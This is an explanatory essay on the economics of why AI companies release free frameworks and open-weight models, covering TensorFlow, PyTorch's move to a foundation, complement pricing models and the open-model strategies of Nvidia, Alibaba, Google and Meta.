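# Why AI companies give away software and models, and who gains

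## What AI firms release, and what people expected in 2015

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) give away much of what they make. Google, Facebook (now Meta) and Microsoft have published research and free programming tools since at least the mid-2010s. Several developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, also let anyone download finished AI models. Competitors can use this material too, so it is not obvious how a profit-seeking firm gains from releasing it. It is also unclear who else gains, because that depends on what people can do with the free material. In 2015 many people in the industry expected free tools to spread the ability to build AI very widely.

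### The parts of an AI system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, a program repeatedly gives the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts each weight to reduce that error. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of processors and lasts weeks or months. The weights stop changing when training ends, and anyone who has them can then run the model on new input, which is called inference. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but the total is large for a service with millions of users. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adapts existing weights to a particular task, such as sorting legal contracts.

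Programmers do this work with a framework, software for building and training neural networks. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch are the best-known examples. A framework contains no trained model. The programmer describes the network, and the framework calculates how each weight should change and passes the arithmetic to the processors. *TensorFlow: Large-Scale Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Distributed Systems*, Google's technical paper on its system, explains that the same software usually handles inference too.

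A developer can release some of these parts and keep the rest, and the value of a release to an outsider depends heavily on which parts are missing.

| Release | What the user gets | What the user must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A description of a method and its results | Code, data, computing power for training, researchers who can rebuild the method, customers |
| Framework | Tools for building, training and running networks | A model design, data, computing power for training, engineers, customers |
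| Training code | The procedure for making one model | Data, computing power for training, engineers, customers |
| Data | Examples to train on | Code, computing power for training, engineers, customers |
| Weights | A finished model to run or fine-tune | Computing power for inference, engineers, data for any fine-tuning, customers |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Developers usually don't release the training data or the full training code. Only the release of weights saves users the cost of training a model, and no release provides them with processors or customers. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the products or paid interface of its developer or the developer's partners. They don't have to run their own processors, but the developer can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it.

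People often call open-weight models "open source", a term from ordinary software that fits them badly. Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. Someone who has the code and a licence to use it can find the line that causes a fault, change it and rebuild the program on a cheap computer. Nobody writes a neural network's weights line by line or can read them that way. A user can alter the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, but cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it without the data, the training code and a great deal of computing power.

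*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into eight components, including computing power, data, source code, weights and human labour. Each can be open to a different degree, and different companies often control them. The paper criticises policymakers for treating openness as all or nothing, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which more or less equates "open source" with "open weight". The term "open source" does fit open-weight models in one respect, because once weights are public, the developer can no longer recall or patch the copies, so a user's access does not depend on the developer's continued goodwill.

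### Google releases TensorFlow

For years, Google had shared its ideas but kept its code private. Between 2002 and 2004, it published papers on its internal systems for storing and processing data across many machines. Outsiders wrote their own software based on these papers, and companies such as Cloudera formed around that software. *TensorFlow and Open Sourced Machine Intelligence*, a commentary on a Harvard site, recounts this history.

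Google's first large system for neural networks, DistBelief, dated from 2011. It was hard to configure and relied so heavily on Google's own infrastructure that researchers found it nearly impossible to share their code outside the company, according to Dean and Monga's *TensorFlow* (2015). Google built TensorFlow to fix these problems, and on 9 November 2015 released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The release included tools, tutorials and example model designs, and Dean and Monga promised that a complete image-recognition model would follow soon. More than 50 Google products had already adopted TensorFlow, according to *The Search Giant Is Making Its AI Open Source* (2015).

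The first public version of TensorFlow ran on only one machine, while Google's internal version ran across thousands, as the Harvard commentary pointed out. An outside company could learn the tool and build modest products with it. To train models at anything near Google's scale, it would have had to write its own software for spreading the work across many machines, and obtain the machines.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave the official reasons in *TensorFlow: smarter machine learning, for everyone*. He wrote that the software could have more impact if people outside the company used it too, and that researchers, engineers and hobbyists would exchange ideas faster "through working code rather than just research papers", which would speed up research and improve the technology for everybody. Code does help with this, because it has to include the small choices that make a method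 work, which papers often omit. Facebook's *FAIR open sources deep learning modules for Torch* had made the same argument in January of that year, when the company's researchers released add-ons for Torch, an existing free framework. Their fastest module ran one common operation up to 23.5 times as fast as the best public code, but at most 1.84 times as fast on the smallest filters.

Within days, commentators had suggested several business reasons for the release. The business newsletter Stratechery gave the most developed explanation in *TensorFlow and Monetizing Intellectual Property*. It argued that Google needed software, data, and the infrastructure to process the data in order to profit from machine learning. Google's lead in data and infrastructure was large and hard to copy, so software was probably the weakest of the three. If Google gave the software away, experts everywhere would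 help improve it, students would learn with it, and the industry's default tool would already suit Google's data centres. Stratechery compared the move with Android, the free phone operating system that Google had used to protect its search business. Lukas Biewald, a former search engineer at Yahoo, emphasised data more. In *Google Open-Sourcing TensorFlow Shows AI's Future Is Data*, he argued that companies with data nobody else has can safely release their code, but would never release the data. The Harvard commentary added that Google would gain future customers for its cloud service, which rents out computing power, and would find it easier to recruit researchers who like to work in the open.

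These writers based their account on Google's business and couldn't see its internal discussions. Their account still fits what Google did that day, which was to open-source the library and keep the data, the data centres and the version that runs on many machines. It is also compatible with Pichai's, since faster research everywhere is good for Google if Google is unusually well placed to use the results.

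TensorFlow appeared only in November 2015, but according to Google's *Computer Systems for Machine Learning*, it became that year's most "forked" new project on the code-sharing site GitHub, meaning that more people made their own copy of it than of any other new project. Forks measure interest better than use. In July 2016, *Google Sprints Ahead in AI Building Blocks, Leaving Rivals Wary* (Clark, 2016) described a race among technology companies to supply such tools, with Google in the lead.

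### The promise to "democratize" AI

As companies made these releases, more people came to believe that AI would soon belong to everyone. TechCentral.ie's *Facebook open-sources new AI smarts* (2015) reported that Soumith Chintala, a research engineer at Facebook, expected the Torch modules to help start-ups that lacked the expertise to develop such tools themselves. Dean and Monga told readers that the most important thing about TensorFlow was "that it's yours".

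Microsoft turned the idea into a slogan, "democratizing AI", which its chief executive, Nadella (2016), announced as a goal at a company conference in September 2016, in *Satya Nadella: Microsoft Ignite 2016*. Nadella compared it with the printing press, which by Nadella's figures took the world from about 30,000 books to 12 million in fifty years, and argued that technology had made information easier to create as well as to access, and should now do the same for intelligence. In practice, Microsoft mostly offered rental. Developers could pay to have Microsoft's models process an image or a recording, or hire processors in its cloud to train models of their own. Microsoft's *Democratizing AI* promised the world's most powerful AI supercomputer to "anyone, via the cloud", with support for TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch alongside the company's own framework. Customers would gain a great deal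 of access to Microsoft's models and processors but, unlike a printer who bought a press, would not own them.

OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, had the most ambitious version. Its founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI's founding announcement, 2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted a slightly more cautious wording that week, ending "as is possible safely". The founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, one of the two co-chairs, said this would protect against concentrated power, because no small group could dominate with AI if everyone had it. The backers had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Its founders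 evidently did not think that staying among the leaders would soon require spending on that scale.

*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) describes a year of argument over how open AI research should be, with people who worked on AI safety on both sides.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, is still useful because Bostrom states his assumptions. By openness he mainly meant releasing code and publishing algorithms and ideas promptly. He expected the near-term effect to be positive but small, since so much was already public. He also expected free software to have some equalizing effect, provided people had the hardware and skill to use it.

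Bostrom also saw that firms had selfish reasons to be open. A company can profit from an idea it gives away if it owns complementary assets, the other things needed to make money from the idea. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a better way to reach ore. Rivals may copy the method, but the company still gains from its own deposits. Openness also helps firms hire, because able young researchers want to publish and build a reputation.

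If code is free and every developer has the same algorithms, differences in performance must come mainly from computing power and data. Bostrom expected more groups to reach nearly the state of the art under those conditions, and influence over AI to follow existing wealth and political power more closely. This seemed unlikely to produce a monopoly, because Bostrom took computing power to be spread fairly widely, including across countries. A single company seemed more likely to stumble on a decisive algorithm than to gain a comparable advantage by controlling most of the world's processors.

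Bostrom also uses a deliberately simple model to show why openness might favour small groups. In the model, an AI system needs *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at rate *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers finds a particular idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. With ten researchers and *ry* = 0.1, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher if one idea is missing, which is a little less than its advantage in size. If three are missing, it is about 290 times as likely. Publishing ideas reduces the number that each group must find for itself, which helps small groups most. But the model does not include processors. If the obstacle is the cost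 of training, sharing ideas does little to help a small group catch up.

Bostrom and Stratechery both thought free code would shift competition to data and computing power. Stratechery expected this to benefit Google, whose infrastructure few could match. Bostrom considered the more extreme possibility that one actor would control most of the world's computing power, and thought it unlikely. Both could be partly right if a handful of companies together held far more processors than anyone else, but no single company held most of them.

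Much of Bostrom's paper deals with a different danger, that a close race would leave no developer free to pause and make an advanced system safe. In that discussion, Bostrom also makes a point that applies directly to the promises of 2015. If a laboratory can start open and close later, when its work becomes more powerful, its early openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share what comes afterwards.

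### Three predictions, and two kinds of ability

Few of these statements amount to a forecast that evidence could refute. Together, though, they imply three:

1. Many more people will learn to build things with AI.
2. Top talent will spread across more firms, universities and countries.
3. Computing power, and with it the ability to make leading systems, will spread too.

Of these forecasts, Google and Facebook came closest to stating the one about skills, which also follows most directly from free tools. Counts of developers, projects and job advertisements can test it. The case that talent would spread is weaker. A researcher no longer had to join Google to use its software, which removed one reason to go there. But according to both Bostrom and the Harvard commentary, openness would help companies recruit. If they were right, a release that trained thousands of newcomers could also draw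 the best of them to the firm that made it. Free frameworks don't supply computing power. Bostrom assumed that it was already widely spread, and Microsoft proposed to rent it out. Free software could even out the ability to build leading systems only if existing access to computing power, or renting it, was enough.

The forecasts also concern two different abilities, using AI and making it. Using AI means getting work out of an existing model, whether by paying for a closed one, running an open-weight one or fine-tuning it. Making AI, in the sense that matters for the balance of power, means training a model that competes with the best. Uber was using AI in 2016 when it began checking drivers' identities from selfies with Microsoft's face-recognition service, one of Nadella's examples. It needed a phone app and a contract, but did not have to train a face-recognition model.

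Talk of democratizing AI often didn't distinguish between making AI and using it. Nadella promised "creation and access" in a single phrase, and Bostrom wrote of actors able to "wield" near state-of-the-art AI, which could mean either. The two were easy to confuse at the time because frameworks came without models, so people who downloaded a framework usually had to train something themselves, however small. Open weights later let people use models they didn't have the means to build. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records can keep using that copy whatever the developer decides later, but to get a better model it must wait until a company with the data and processors to train one also chooses to give it away.

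## How giving away one product raises profits on another

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the fees it could have charged for access, but it can still earn more overall if the people who take the free model buy more of something else it sells. This works for products that customers use together, such as cars and petrol, which economists call complements. When the price of one falls, demand for the other rises. A trained model and the computing service that runs it are complements because a customer who wants answers from the model needs both.

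### Why firms want their complements to be cheap

Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former product manager at Microsoft, used this idea to explain free software in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). Large public companies were paying programmers to write software that anyone could have for free, and Spolsky believed these companies still wanted to make a profit. A company's own product sells best when its complements sell at the commodity price, the low price that results when many competitors offer goods that buyers can't tell apart. So, Spolsky wrote, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." The idea was already circulating by then. *Laws of Tech*, an essay on the same pattern, points to a long discussion of it in *Information Rules* (1999), a best-selling book by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. Varian later worked as an economist at Google.

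In Spolsky's history of the personal computer, the strategy worked, but it ended up benefiting Microsoft instead of IBM. IBM built its PC from standard parts and published a manual on how they connected so that other firms could make memory cards, printers and hard drives for it. These cheap add-ons made the PC more attractive, but other manufacturers also used IBM's documentation to copy the PC itself. Microsoft had taken care not to give IBM an exclusive licence to the operating system, so it could sell the same system to all of them. PCs became cheap and interchangeable, and their makers struggled to earn a profit, while Microsoft gained from every extra machine they sold.

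Software with no licence fee still costs money to use. Spolsky counted the time it takes to set up a product, retrain staff and convert existing work as part of its price. Someone who downloads open weights likewise has to pay for processors and engineers, which gives a company that sells processors a reason to release models for free.

### A model and the computing that runs it

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed complements in 1838, using the example of two monopolists, one selling copper and the other selling zinc to makers of brass. Each sets its price without considering that a higher price also reduces the other's sales. Together they charge more and earn less than a single owner of both metals would.

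Suppose one company has the only good AI model and another has the only computing service that can run it. Customers buy the two together, and the number of units they buy is 100 minus the sum of the two prices. Neither company has any costs. If the price of the model is *m* and the price of computing is *c*, the computing company earns *c* × (100 − *m* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is half of 100 − *m*. Likewise, the model company earns the most when *m* is half of 100 − *c*. Both conditions hold only when each company charges 33.3. Customers then buy 33.3 units, and each company earns 1,111. Users' surplus, the amount by which the service is worth more to them than they pay, is 556.

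Suppose somebody releases an equally good model for free. The computing company raises its price to 50, sells 50 units and earns 2,500. Customers also benefit, because the two products together now cost 50 instead of 66.7, and their surplus rises to 1,250. The computing company gains 1,389, so it would pay up to that amount to have a free model exist. The company that used to sell the model loses 1,111, which is less than the computing company gains, because the lower total price brings in new customers.

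| Model | Computing | Total price | Model seller earns | Computing seller earns | Users' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | One seller | 66.7 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 556 |
| Free | One seller | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| One seller | Many sellers | 50 | 2,500 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Free | Many sellers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

The profit goes to whoever owns the layer that stays scarce. If many companies offer identical computing, competition pushes its price down to its cost, which is zero in this example. If the model is also free, users get the whole 5,000. If only one company sells a model, that company earns the 2,500 instead, so a company with a closed model has as much reason to want cheap computing as a computing company has to want free models.

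Open-weight models are often somewhat worse than the best closed ones, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If every unit is worth 20 less to users with the free model than with the closed one, the closed model's owner can charge at most 20 before customers leave. The computing company then charges 40 and earns 1,600, still 489 more than it earned with no free model available, while the model company's profit falls from 1,111 to 800. The computing company can therefore gain from funding a free model even if few people use it, because the free model limits what the better model's owner can charge.

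Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that open-weight models already limit what closed developers can charge. They compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that cost $1.15 per million output tokens (pieces of words), with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25. They argue that customers can switch models by changing a setting, so a closed developer that raised its prices sharply would lose business to models like MiniMax's. But a price gap of more than twenty to one suggests that many customers don't regard the two as close substitutes. Spolsky warned that hardware companies find it very hard to turn software into a commodity, because small differences keep people loyal to what they know. Language models are easier to swap than office software because they take in text and return text. But they differ in quality, and a cheaper model is of little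 use to a buyer whose task only the best model can do.

### Which assets stay scarce

In 1986, the economist David Teece asked why inventing firms so often lose the profits to others. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, restates his answer and applies it to AI. An inventor's profit depends on how well it can keep others from using the knowledge behind the invention (appropriability) and on who controls the complementary assets, such as the ore deposits in Bostrom's mining example. Complementary assets protect profits when they are specialised to the invention and have few substitutes, but not when they are generic and anyone can obtain them. The paper's example is synthetic insulin, a market that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after their formulation patents expired, thanks to their brands and distribution.

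In these terms, a firm that publishes weights gives up appropriability on purpose and relies on its complementary assets. Azoulay and colleagues list six that matter for large models:

- the hardware and software for training
- the capacity to serve a finished model to users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- private training data
- the information that users generate as they use a model

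They expect a few large companies to control enough of these to limit newcomers to building applications, even when technical knowledge spreads widely. One of their examples is Meta, which in early 2024 was preparing to train its next Llama model on equipment that included 350,000 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $10 billion at retail. Meta could publish the model's weights and still keep the machines that would train the next version.

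Garicano and Saa-Requejo place the scarcity further down, in chips. They describe model developers as caught between customers who can leave at once and suppliers with monopolies in their own layers. Using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, they expected AI processors to take 60% of one of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, in 2026, up from 9% in 2025. But they also noticed that Nvidia and TSMC were rationing orders instead of raising prices until demand matched supply, which the simple model doesn't predict. They think the two companies were holding prices down to make the market grow, hoping to earn more later. If so, the owner of a scarce layer may let its customers keep part of the gain from free models for years.

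### When a firm owns both products

The numbers so far show why a computing company wants models to be cheap, but not why it would publish one. If the company had trained the second model itself, it could have offered it only on its own machines, at no extra charge, and earned the same 2,500, so publishing the weights has to bring some further benefit.

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argue in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) that a firm gains by releasing code if the extra profit on its complementary product exceeds the profit it would have made by selling the code. A firm whose software trails the market leader's is more likely to gain, because it gives up less profit.

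In Leisten's economic model, an AI developer chooses whether to keep its AI model closed or open it (*Open (?) AI*, 2025, summarised in Jamison and Yu's *Competing for the Future of AI*, 2026). A developer that stays closed sells access to its model and applications. One that opens gives the model away and earns money from a complementary service, such as hosting the model or working with large companies that use it. Opening can be more profitable if the service makes enough money and outside developers build applications that increase demand for it.

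The earlier example shows how demanding those conditions are. If outside applications raise demand by a fifth, so that customers buy 120 minus the total price, the most profitable price for computing becomes 60 and total profit rises from 2,500 to 3,600. A company that releases its model and does all the hosting earns 1,100 more than if it had kept the model closed. But anyone with the weights can host the model. If the other hosts also charge 60, the company needs about 69% of the hosting business to match the 2,500 it could have earned by staying closed. If they charge less, it needs an even larger share.

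### Nvidia, Alibaba, Google and Meta

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, is well placed to profit from open models whichever host customers choose, because most hosts run their models on its processors. When Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion, it told investors that Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Together AI, which host models for other companies, had cut AI costs by up to ten times by running open models on its Blackwell chips. As a chipmaker, Nvidia has an obvious reason to tell investors that free models make its chips cheaper to use. The same announcement introduced Nemotron 3, Nvidia's own family of open models.

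Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open AI models over five years, according to a regulatory filing reported in The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* and confirmed by executives. The Decoder describes the plan partly as an answer to Chinese open-weight models and partly as a way to keep developers on Nvidia hardware. Fortune (2026) put Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $89 billion for a single quarter. At that rate, raising data-centre sales by about 1.5% would bring in enough revenue to cover the models' average cost of $5.2 billion a year, before the expense of making the extra chips. Few other companies could recover that much from such a small percentage increase in their main business.

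The newsletter A Letter a Day calls this "layer defense": a company that is strong in one layer pays for free products in another so that nobody can charge much there. Closed developers spend much of their revenue on processors, so the newsletter oversimplifies when it says that any money they charge for their models is lost to processor demand. A stronger reason for Nvidia to support open models is that they widen its range of customers. Fortune reported that $49 billion of the $89 billion came from hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Buyers of that size can bargain hard or design their own chips, as Google does. A bank or government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is a new customer with much less bargaining power.

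Nvidia gives different reasons in public. In July 2026, after the White House floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted the company's letter against restrictions on open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It says that open weights support American sovereignty and prosperity, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. These arguments could all be sound and still suit Nvidia, which sells the chips. The letter also concedes that a developer can't control weights after release. By the end of the week, 235 companies had signed it, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an analysis by RedMonk, a research firm whose customers include Google, IBM and Microsoft.

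RedMonk thinks that Alibaba and Google have pursued models more aggressively than Amazon and Microsoft partly to bring customers to their clouds. This is harder than selling chips, because users can run an Alibaba model on another company's cloud. Alibaba appears to have chosen its licences with this in mind. It released a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion parameters (roughly, weights) under the same permissive Apache licence as TensorFlow, but restricted commercial use of the version with 2.4 trillion parameters. The small model can attract developers who may later want a bigger one, and the restricted licence makes it harder for rival clouds to sell the large model. Alibaba also doesn't have to cover the whole cost from cloud sales. RedMonk counts it among the Chinese developers that receive state support, through channels such as an $8 billion national investment fund for AI.

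Google gives away less, since its free Gemma models are small. It trains them on the output of its closed Gemini models, a method called distillation. Developers can run Gemma on modest machines, and those who need a more capable model can pay for Gemini. Free tools that suit Google's data centres can also bring business to them, as Stratechery argued about TensorFlow in 2015. Google's advertising profits can pay for the work, so Gemma doesn't have to earn back its cost quickly.

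The argument is looser for Meta, which profits from advertising, because nobody buys an advertisement together with a language model. Meta mainly uses models in products that carry advertising, so it gains if models are cheap and no rival can charge it for access. Spolsky described a similar case in 2002, when the entertainment company AOL Time Warner was funding a free web browser. He argued that it was in the company's interest to make sure nobody could charge money for the means of delivering entertainment. According to Jamison and Yu, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has given a broader aim for the Llama models, which is to gain market share and build an ecosystem around Meta. Azoulay and colleagues add recruitment and influence over industry standards as reasons why one giant might open its models when others keep theirs closed. They doubted that Meta would keep doing this under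 competitive pressure, and it has since kept some of its newer models closed.

### When someone else takes the benefit

A developer that publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence cannot choose who profits from running them. IBM had the same problem after publishing its PC manual. A Letter a Day reports that Airbnb chose Alibaba's Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service agent, and that Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If a company like Airbnb runs a freely licensed Qwen model on an American cloud, the cloud provider collects the hosting fee and Alibaba gets nothing.

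Cloud companies have a reason to let others release free models. Amazon can rent processors to people who run a free model whether or not Amazon trained it. In 2025 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." If every cloud company took his view, each might wait for another to pay for a free model, even when the model would earn them more together than it cost. Nvidia has less reason to wait because it receives so much of the gain wherever the model runs.

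The mechanism also fails when a firm makes its own product cheap along with the complement. Spolsky's example was Sun Microsystems, which sold computers and gave away software to increase demand for them. Sun also promoted Java, a programming system that let the same program run on any manufacturer's machine, which made it easier for customers to buy cheaper machines from other companies. With cheap software and interchangeable hardware, Sun was moving toward the last row of the table, where users get everything. Netscape, by contrast, gave away its browser to sell server software, but the server business did poorly and Netscape's new owner eventually dropped it.

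Some AI developers have little else to sell. RedMonk doubts that start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot can easily make money from models that anyone can copy, and notes that Moonshot put a more restrictive licence on Kimi K3 than on K2. Poolside, a $12 billion American developer, has nevertheless refocused entirely on open models. Its co-founder Eiso Kant told Newcomer the decision was ideological. Nvidia, one of Poolside's investors, could sell more chips because of Poolside's models even if Poolside never makes a profit. Such a start-up can keep going as long as investors or governments fund it, but the product that its free models help to sell may belong to its backers.

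Jamison and Yu tried to measure whether immediate gains are enough to explain what developers release. They scored open-weight models from companies including Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek on six aspects of openness, and combined the scores with data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, on how many developers adopted each one. Money earned directly from the extra adoption covered less than half the estimated cost of openness. They argue that knowledge gained from outside developers covers the rest, by improving the company's next model and bringing in more users later.

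Jamison and Yu had no figures for what openness cost these companies, so they inferred the cost from the companies' choices, assuming each was maximising its profit. Changing one of their starting assumptions altered the estimates enormously, although the long-run share remained the larger one. That share also included whatever the immediate gains didn't explain, so the estimates could count a release made for prestige, or to hurt a rival, as an investment in knowledge from outside.

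## What comes back from outside users, and who controls the project

Outsiders can also help a company that releases free software by finding faults in the software, adding features, writing tutorials and teaching it to students. If enough people adopt it, other companies start making their own products work with it. The company that released the software gets this help for free and usually still decides what the next version will contain. But that control can deter some of the companies with the most to contribute.

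Haese and Peukert tracked 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub before and after a new company began contributing. Outsiders contributed more after the company joined and kept doing so over the following year, and the projects' owners contributed more too. Companies may prefer to join projects that are already growing quickly, so their arrival may not have caused all of the increase. Google got similar help from a direct competitor when Microsoft adopted Chromium, Google's free core for web browsers, for its Edge browser. New contributors arrived, and people reported and fixed more security faults.

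### Access rights, control rights and hold-up

A free licence gives outsiders the right to use and modify a technology (access rights), but one company can keep the right to decide how it develops (control rights). Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, argue that outside companies care about both. A company often has to invest in a new technology before it knows how it will make money from it, and no contract can cover everything that might happen in between. After the company invests, whoever controls the technology can change it to the company's disadvantage, or threaten to. Economists call this hold-up.

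Suppose a chip maker can spend 10 to make its processors work with a framework, and would then earn an extra 16 from selling them. Once it has spent the 10, the framework's owner can threaten to drop support for its chips. If the two companies settle by splitting the 16 equally, the chip maker gets 8 and loses 2 overall. A chip maker that foresees this won't invest, even though the work would earn more than it costs.

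An application developer is in a safer position. Suppose it also spends 10 to earn 16, but can keep 12 of that even if the framework's owner refuses to cooperate, because the developer's program uses only the ordinary commands that every user relies on. The two companies can bargain only over the remaining 4, so the developer ends up with 14 and goes ahead. A chip maker has no such fallback, because it must write code that carries out the framework's basic operations on its own processors and keep that code working as the framework's internals change. Yue and Nagle therefore predicted that if an owner gave up control, chip makers would increase their contributions more than application developers would.

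Access rights give outsiders some protection, because anyone who dislikes the owner's decisions can copy the code and develop it separately. Haese and Peukert recount that when the company behind Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, changed its licence in 2021, the community split and others built alternative versions. The right to copy is less useful to a chip maker, because a separate copy of PyTorch that supports its processors is worth little if its customers stay with the original.

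### PyTorch leaves Meta

Facebook, later renamed Meta, released PyTorch in 2017 and controlled it for the next five years. Only Meta employees could merge new code, because Meta ran its own services on the latest version and the public copy mirrored an internal one. In September 2022 Meta announced it was moving the project to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software. AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia took seats on the board. The licence stayed the same, so the move changed who controlled the project but not who had access to it, which is rare and makes the case useful to economists.

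Meta gave up only part of its control. PyTorch (2022) announced that the board would make business decisions, while technical ones would stay with individual maintainers. In *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research*, Meta promised that the move would not change the code or the way developers worked. In mid-2024 Meta employees were still the only people who could merge changes. But Meta could no longer decide alone to stop supporting another company's chips, and Linux Foundation staff told Yue and Nagle that chip support was the kind of concern that came before the board.

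Yue and Nagle collected the code changes made to PyTorch on GitHub between April 2020 and September 2023, and worked out contributors' employers from their email addresses and profiles. About a third of the 4,138 contributors worked for Meta, and this group made more than 70% of the changes. Yue and Nagle recorded whether each person made any change in each month. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because Meta had privately approached a handful of companies that spring.

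Nobody could observe what would have happened if PyTorch had stayed with Meta, so the study used three comparison groups. The first was contributors with no known corporate employer, including people at universities. The second was employees of cloud and application companies, whom the study compared with employees of chip makers. The third was company employees who worked on TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. This last comparison checked for the effect of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which increased interest in all kinds of AI software.

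The study's estimates imply the following shares of contributors who were active in an average month:

| Contributors' employer | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | After September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| All outside companies | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| Outside chip makers | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Outside cloud and application companies | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| No known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

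Yue and Nagle report a 25.7% increase for outside companies, but they divided the increase by the later level. Measured from the earlier level, it is about 35%. The estimate for all outside companies together in the period after the announcement is too noisy to rule out chance. The result for chip makers is much firmer and holds against all three comparison groups. Their employees' monthly participation roughly doubled, while that of cloud and application companies fell slightly.

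Participation by Meta's employees rose during the transition, then fell back to about its earlier level as experienced Meta maintainers left the project. The overall gain in activity was therefore very small. Control rights theory predicts such a fall, since a company has less reason to invest in a project it no longer directs. But Meta chose when to hand PyTorch over, and may have done so because it already planned to do less of the work.

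Nvidia made more changes to PyTorch than any other outside company but, unlike other chip makers, contributed less after the move. Until March 2021 its graphics processors were the only ones PyTorch fully supported. Most users owned Nvidia chips, so Meta could hardly have dropped support for them, and Nvidia had little to fear from Meta's control. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia may even have lost influence when other companies gained votes. If hold-up had been deterring anyone, it was Nvidia's challengers, such as Intel, Apple and Google. The study counts Google as a chip maker because nearly all of its changes helped PyTorch run on Google's own processors.

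A seat on the board seems to have mattered less than the end of Meta's sole control. The monthly share of active contributors rose from about 4% to 19% among chip makers with no seat on the first board, and from 15% to 21% among those with one. However, those without a seat had already reached 14% before the public announcement, when few companies were supposed to know about the plan. Either the news had spread, or these companies had another reason to work on PyTorch. Their customers may already have been using it, so they had to support it whoever was in charge. The comparison with TensorFlow can't rule this out, because TensorFlow was losing ground at the time.

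Meta still benefits from chip makers' work on PyTorch. PyTorch is its main framework and it buys processors in enormous numbers, so each additional make of chip that runs PyTorch well gives it another possible supplier. Meta also shares some of the upkeep with other companies. The PyTorch Foundation has 33 members, and Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia all help provide the systems that test new code (PyTorch Foundation, 2026).

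### How PyTorch overtook TensorFlow

TensorFlow had a head start of more than a year over PyTorch but lost its lead among researchers. The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (2019) counted papers at major conferences that mentioned either framework, leaving out papers by Google and Facebook employees. At CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, papers using PyTorch rose from 82 to 280 between 2018 and 2019, while those using TensorFlow rose from 116 to 125. At ACL, a conference on language processing, PyTorch went from 26 to 103 and TensorFlow from 34 to 33.

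Horace He, who wrote the article, had worked on PyTorch as an intern, but his explanation is specific enough to be useful. PyTorch behaved like ordinary code in Python, the language most researchers already used, so they could stop a program at any line and inspect it, which was much harder in TensorFlow. Google was also free to change the recommended way of writing TensorFlow models, and it did so several times, so users had to learn each new method. Once most researchers had moved to PyTorch, code and collaborators were easier to find there, which gave the rest a reason to follow.

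Companies switched to PyTorch more slowly because TensorFlow was better suited to running finished models on phones and busy servers, and they had already built systems around it. Job advertisements mentioned TensorFlow three times as often as PyTorch in April 2019, but only twice as often by the time Futurum Group published *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow’s Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning*. New graduates were also likely to bring PyTorch to their employers.

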